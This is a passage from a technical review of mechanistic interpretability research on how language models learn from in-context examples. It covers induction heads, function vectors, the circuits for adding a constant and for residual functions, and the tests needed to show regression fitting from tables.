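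With looser matching, a model could treat 8 as similar to 7 and copy 15, which is the nearest-neighbour rule. Copying from both neighbours would make 15 and 19 more likely, but not necessarily 17, because the model chooses among tokens. If a model splits longer numbers into several tokens, the same digits will recur throughout a table, so most matches will be coincidences.

Models can also match on meaning. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traces how three open models with three to four billion parameters learn arbitrary labels for sentences, such as "foo" for pleasant ones and "bar" for complaints. About 20 heads in the middle layers store the class of each example sentence at its label. When the model reaches the query, about 90 heads in later layers compare its class with the stored classes and copy the matching labels. About two dozen other heads suppress the most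 recent label, and removing them leaves the model biased towards it.

In one test, Gao and Gao replaced an example sentence with a sentence from the other class but kept the original label, which shifted the model's answer considerably. Replacing it with a different sentence from the same class had almost no effect. This is good evidence for a lookup by class, but the lookup depends on a class the model can already recognise. In a table, the whole task is usually to work out the class from several columns.

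### Function vectors

A model can also infer from examples which task to perform. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the part of the activations that carries this information. They ran a model on many prompts for one task, such as giving the opposite of a word, and recorded each attention head's average output at the last token. They then shuffled the answers in the prompts so that the examples no longer showed the task. They ran the model on these shuffled prompts, replacing one head's output at a time with its average from the original prompts, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

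In GPT-J, which has 448 heads, they selected the ten with the largest average effect over many tasks. The function vector for a task t is the sum of these heads' average outputs:

v_t = Σ ā_t(head)

Adding this vector to the activations about a third of the way through the model's layers often makes the model perform the task on a new prompt that has no useful examples. The table gives the average accuracy on six tasks, counting only queries that the model answers correctly when it has ten proper examples.

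| Prompt | GPT-J | GPT-J with function vector | Llama 2 70B | Llama 2 70B with function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 5.5% | 57.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |
| Shuffled examples | 39.1% | 90.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The vector also works in ordinary sentences. When the prompt was a sentence beginning "The word 'x' means", GPT-J gave the opposite of the word 1.5 percent of the time without the vector and 55.2 percent with it.

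According to Todd and colleagues, a function vector triggers a procedure that the model carries out in later layers, and does not itself contain a dictionary of opposites. Adding the vector in late layers has much less effect, which supports this interpretation. Function vectors for these tasks are evidence of retrieval, because the model already learned opposites, capitals and French words in training. For a random linear function, the vector would also have to carry the coefficients.

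*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* finds that a function vector is approximately a sum of small signals, one from each example, and that examples that make the task clear get more weight than ambiguous ones. In the earlier case of capitals and largest cities, the pair Australia and Sydney should therefore get more weight than the pair Japan and Tokyo.

### Which heads matter more

Induction heads and function-vector heads could both explain in-context learning. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared them in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They ablated each kind of head and measured accuracy on 19 language tasks with ten examples per prompt.

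Some heads behave partly like induction heads and partly like function-vector heads, so the researchers also ablated the top heads of each kind except those in the top 2 percent of the other. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads in this way reduced accuracy about as little as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy.

Earlier work had favoured induction heads partly because it instead measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Induction heads matter more for that measure in all but the smallest models. Many function-vector heads behave like induction heads early in training and change later. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that the copying done by induction heads may be a step towards learning the more abstract mechanism of function-vector heads.

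### Adding a fixed number

The study closest to numerical function fitting is *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces* (Hu, Yin and colleagues, 2025). Each prompt contained five examples of the rule x + k, with k between 1 and 30, followed by a new x. With k = 5, the examples could include 3 → 8 and 10 → 15. The main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 1,024 attention heads and answered 87 percent of the queries correctly.

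The researchers first used an optimisation method to find 33 heads that carry information about k. A function vector built from these heads gave an accuracy of 85 percent when it replaced the examples, while one built with the method of Todd and colleagues reached only 31 percent. They then tested which of the 33 heads were necessary, by replacing the others' contributions with averages that carry no information about k:

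| Heads that keep their information about k | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 33 | 85% |
| Those in layers 13 and 15 | 83% |
| Three heads in layers 13 and 15 | 79% |
| Three heads, reduced to six dimensions each | 76% |
| All except those in layers 13 and 15 | 5% |

Each head's output has 128 dimensions, but six directions capture 97 percent of its variation across values of k. With suitable axes, the output's position along each of the six directions rises and falls like a wave as k increases, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 10, 25 and 50.

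Four of these waves encode the last digit of k. A wave with period 10, for example, has the same value for 7, 17 and 27. The waves with periods 25 and 50 distinguish these numbers by their approximate size. Hu and colleagues tested whether the waves have these separate roles by removing some of them. When they removed the four last-digit waves, the model usually got the last digit wrong. When they kept only those four, it usually got the last digit right, even when its full answer was wrong. Removing just the wave with period 2, which should indicate whether k is odd or even, made little difference.

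### How the examples combine

Because attention adds up contributions from earlier tokens, researchers can calculate each example's contribution exactly. The contributions come mainly from the output tokens. When Hu and colleagues mixed examples with different values of k in one prompt, each example still contributed the code for its own difference, y − x. The model therefore appears to subtract x from y separately for each example and then add up the results.

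When all the examples had the same k, if one example gave a weak signal, others tended to give stronger ones, which the researchers interpret as self-correction. In one of the three heads, the correlations between the signal strengths of the ten pairs of examples added up to about −1.7. If the five signals vary equally, their total varies only about 55 percent as much as it would if they were independent.

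The self-correction deals with the model's own errors, because the data contain none and a single example determines k exactly. If noisy data gave two examples with differences of 6 and 8, least squares would estimate k as 7. Adding the codes for 6 and 8 doesn't produce the code for 7, because the period-2 wave marks both as even, and 7 is odd. This code therefore seems better suited to identifying an exact k than to averaging noisy measurements.

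The results are also weaker for Qwen-2.5-7B. It answered 91 percent of the queries correctly, but its best three heads recovered only 29 percent, and only one of them had a clear wave pattern. Hu and colleagues suspect this is because Llama represents every number below 100 as one token, whereas Qwen splits numbers into digits. Most tables contain longer numbers or decimals, which Llama also has to split.

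### A known family or an unknown function?

In this task, Llama calculates k from the examples and applies it to a new input, which is more than copying an output or recalling a fact. The answer need not appear anywhere in the prompt. The result is evidence of a simple kind of function fitting, in which the model chooses a parameter within a known family, as statistical software does. It is simple because the only unknown is one whole number with 30 possible values, and the model learned how to add in pretraining.

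This result gives no evidence that the model can estimate a slope in the same way. Take the rule y = 2x + 1 and the examples 5 → 11 and 10 → 21. Subtracting each input from its output gives 6 and 11, so no single k fits both examples. To find the slope, the model has to compare the two examples and compute (21 − 11) / (10 − 5) = 2. A mechanism that processes each example separately and adds up the differences can't do this.

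*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) studied a similar case in which the examples contradict a familiar function. The prompts contained sums whose answers were all one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5. With 16 examples, Google's Gemma-2 9B followed the new rule 86 percent of the time.

Ye and colleagues traced the extra 1 mainly to six heads. When they replaced these heads' outputs with those from a prompt of correct sums, the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing six random heads had little effect. The six heads have different effects. For example, one makes the number above the ordinary sum more likely, and another makes the ordinary sum itself less likely. The researchers propose that the model computes the ordinary sum for each example, finds how the given answer differs from it, and applies the same correction to the query. On this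 account, the model starts from a prior function and estimates the residual.

Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues (2026) suggest, in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B*, that the model continues some number sequences by retrieving an earlier step between numbers and adding it to the last number, much as an induction head retrieves a token. They gave the model lists of 29 numbers in which the steps eventually repeat. If the steps +2, −5, +7 occur early and +2, −5 occur at the end, the next step should be +7. They then copied activations from the model's run on such a list into its run on a list in which every number was 100. This made the model more likely to answer 100 plus the correct next step from the first list.

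The experiment doesn't show that the model usually does this. Its average error over 10,000 lists was 4.27. Repeating the last number would give an average error of about 5, because the steps are between 1 and 9 in size. Repeating the last number would also score at least as high as the R² of 0.996 that Chowdhury and colleagues emphasise, if the numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 999. They ran the transplant test only on 100 lists that the model had predicted exactly.

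### Unreliable copying

In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) asked whether in-context learning is memorisation or a symbolic algorithm, a procedure that works the same way whatever the symbols are. They used the Pythia models, whose developers published copies saved throughout pretraining.

In the simplest task, a random series of tokens appears twice and the model has to complete the second copy. Nearly all models with at least 410 million parameters did this with more than 95 percent accuracy, and they can't have memorised the series, because it was random. But accuracy was lower for rarer tokens. The gap between common and rare tokens narrowed early in pretraining, levelled off after about 20,000 of the 143,000 training steps, and was similar in models of different sizes.

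Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is neither pure memorisation nor a symbolic algorithm. Their claim that it isn't pure memorisation is well supported, but their claim that it isn't a symbolic algorithm is less certain, because an attention head could apply the same matching procedure to every token and still fail more often on rare tokens, which the model has had less training to represent.

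Another of their tasks resembles a table in which the output is a copy of one column. Each example lists four random words and then repeats the word in one fixed position:

| Position of the repeated word | Pythia-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 78% | 88% |
| Second | 22% | 40% |
| Third | 30% | 34% |
| Fourth | 90% | 99% |

A symbolic algorithm can copy the second or third word just as easily, but both models did it badly. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in another Llama model, which attended more to the first and last columns. Not every language model has this weakness, since Claude Opus 4.6 could find an informative column among as many as 60.

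Niu and colleagues also counted the directions in Pythia-12B's activations that favour the right answer on their own. On all six tasks, the count rose until about training step 20,000 and then declined, although accuracy developed very differently from task to task. The count is therefore weak evidence of how the model solves any particular task.

### Several rules in one network

An accurate model may also use several procedures. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) studied small transformers trained from scratch, not language models. Each prompt lists facts of the form "ab = c" from one or more groups, which are sets of elements with an operation similar to adding hours on a clock. The letters stand for different elements in every prompt, so the network has to infer their roles from the facts. The task is to predict a missing entry in a group's multiplication table,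 which is a function of two inputs.

The main network, with four layers, was almost always right when given enough facts, even if the answer wasn't there to copy. The researchers found several mechanisms:

- **Copying.** One head copies the answer if the same fact appeared earlier. If only the reversed fact "ba = c" appeared, it copies that answer, even in groups where the order matters and the answer may be wrong.
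- **Identity.** One element works like zero in addition and leaves others unchanged. The network recognises it and answers with the other element.
- **Elimination.** Each row of a group's multiplication table contains every element exactly once, as in a sudoku. If a group consists of p, q and r, and the prompt gives pp = q and pq = r, then pr must be p.

In prompts where copying was impossible, recognising the identity could solve 29 percent of the problems, elimination another 39 percent, and chaining facts together another 17 percent. The total of 85 percent is close to the network's average accuracy of 87 percent. But the network was right only about 60 percent of the time on prompts designed to require chaining, so it had learned chaining only partly.

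Random training prompts would not have revealed this mixture, because the two kinds of copying could solve about 80 percent of them, so the researchers had to construct prompts in which only one rule worked. The same problem arises with tables. A language model could copy the output of a very similar row when there is one and estimate a slope when there isn't, and its average error wouldn't show when it used each method.

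### What a mechanistic answer would need to show

No published study appears to have traced how a language model pretrained on text estimates a regression from rows of numbers. The studies of added constants and repeated steps come closest. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses least squares and ridge regression as simplified models of in-context learning. Tang, Jiang and colleagues find that task information concentrates in a few directions of the activations, but say that this does not identify the full circuit.

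A convincing study would start with a model that predicts well and establish how each row affects its predictions. Suppose the inputs are 1, 2, 3 and 4, the outputs are 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the experimenter raises the last output to 11. Least squares for a line through the origin would raise the slope from 2 to Σxᵢyᵢ / Σxᵢ² = 72 / 30 = 2.4. The predictions would change as follows:

| Query | Least squares | Nearest neighbour |
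|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 4.4 → 5.28 | 4 → 4 |
| 10 | 20 → 24 | 8 → 11 |

If the model behaves like least squares, the next step is to find the slope in its activations. A probe can help show where the slope might be, but it might also calculate the slope itself from information about the rows, so it needs a control like the one Akyürek and colleagues used.

The clearest test of whether a model has fitted a linear function is to replace its activations for a slope of 2 with those for a slope of 5. If it has, its answer should change from 6 to 15 at an input of 3, from 20 to 50 at an input of 10, and by the correct amount at every other input. With several columns, changing one coefficient should leave the effects of the other columns unchanged. If the replacement changes only the answers to queries near particular rows, the model is probably storing neighbouring examples.

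The components researchers identify must also account for most of the model's performance. Three attention heads do so in Llama when the function adds a constant, but not in Qwen. A good explanation should predict failures too, such as the drop in accuracy when the same information is spread over more columns.

Outside researchers can't run these tests on Claude or GPT models, because the weights are private. Most of the language models in this section have fewer than 13 billion parameters, and models of that size often predict poorly from tables. Qwen3.5-397B may be a better subject, because its weights are public and it was one of the five models that Ma and colleagues found to predict well from real tables.
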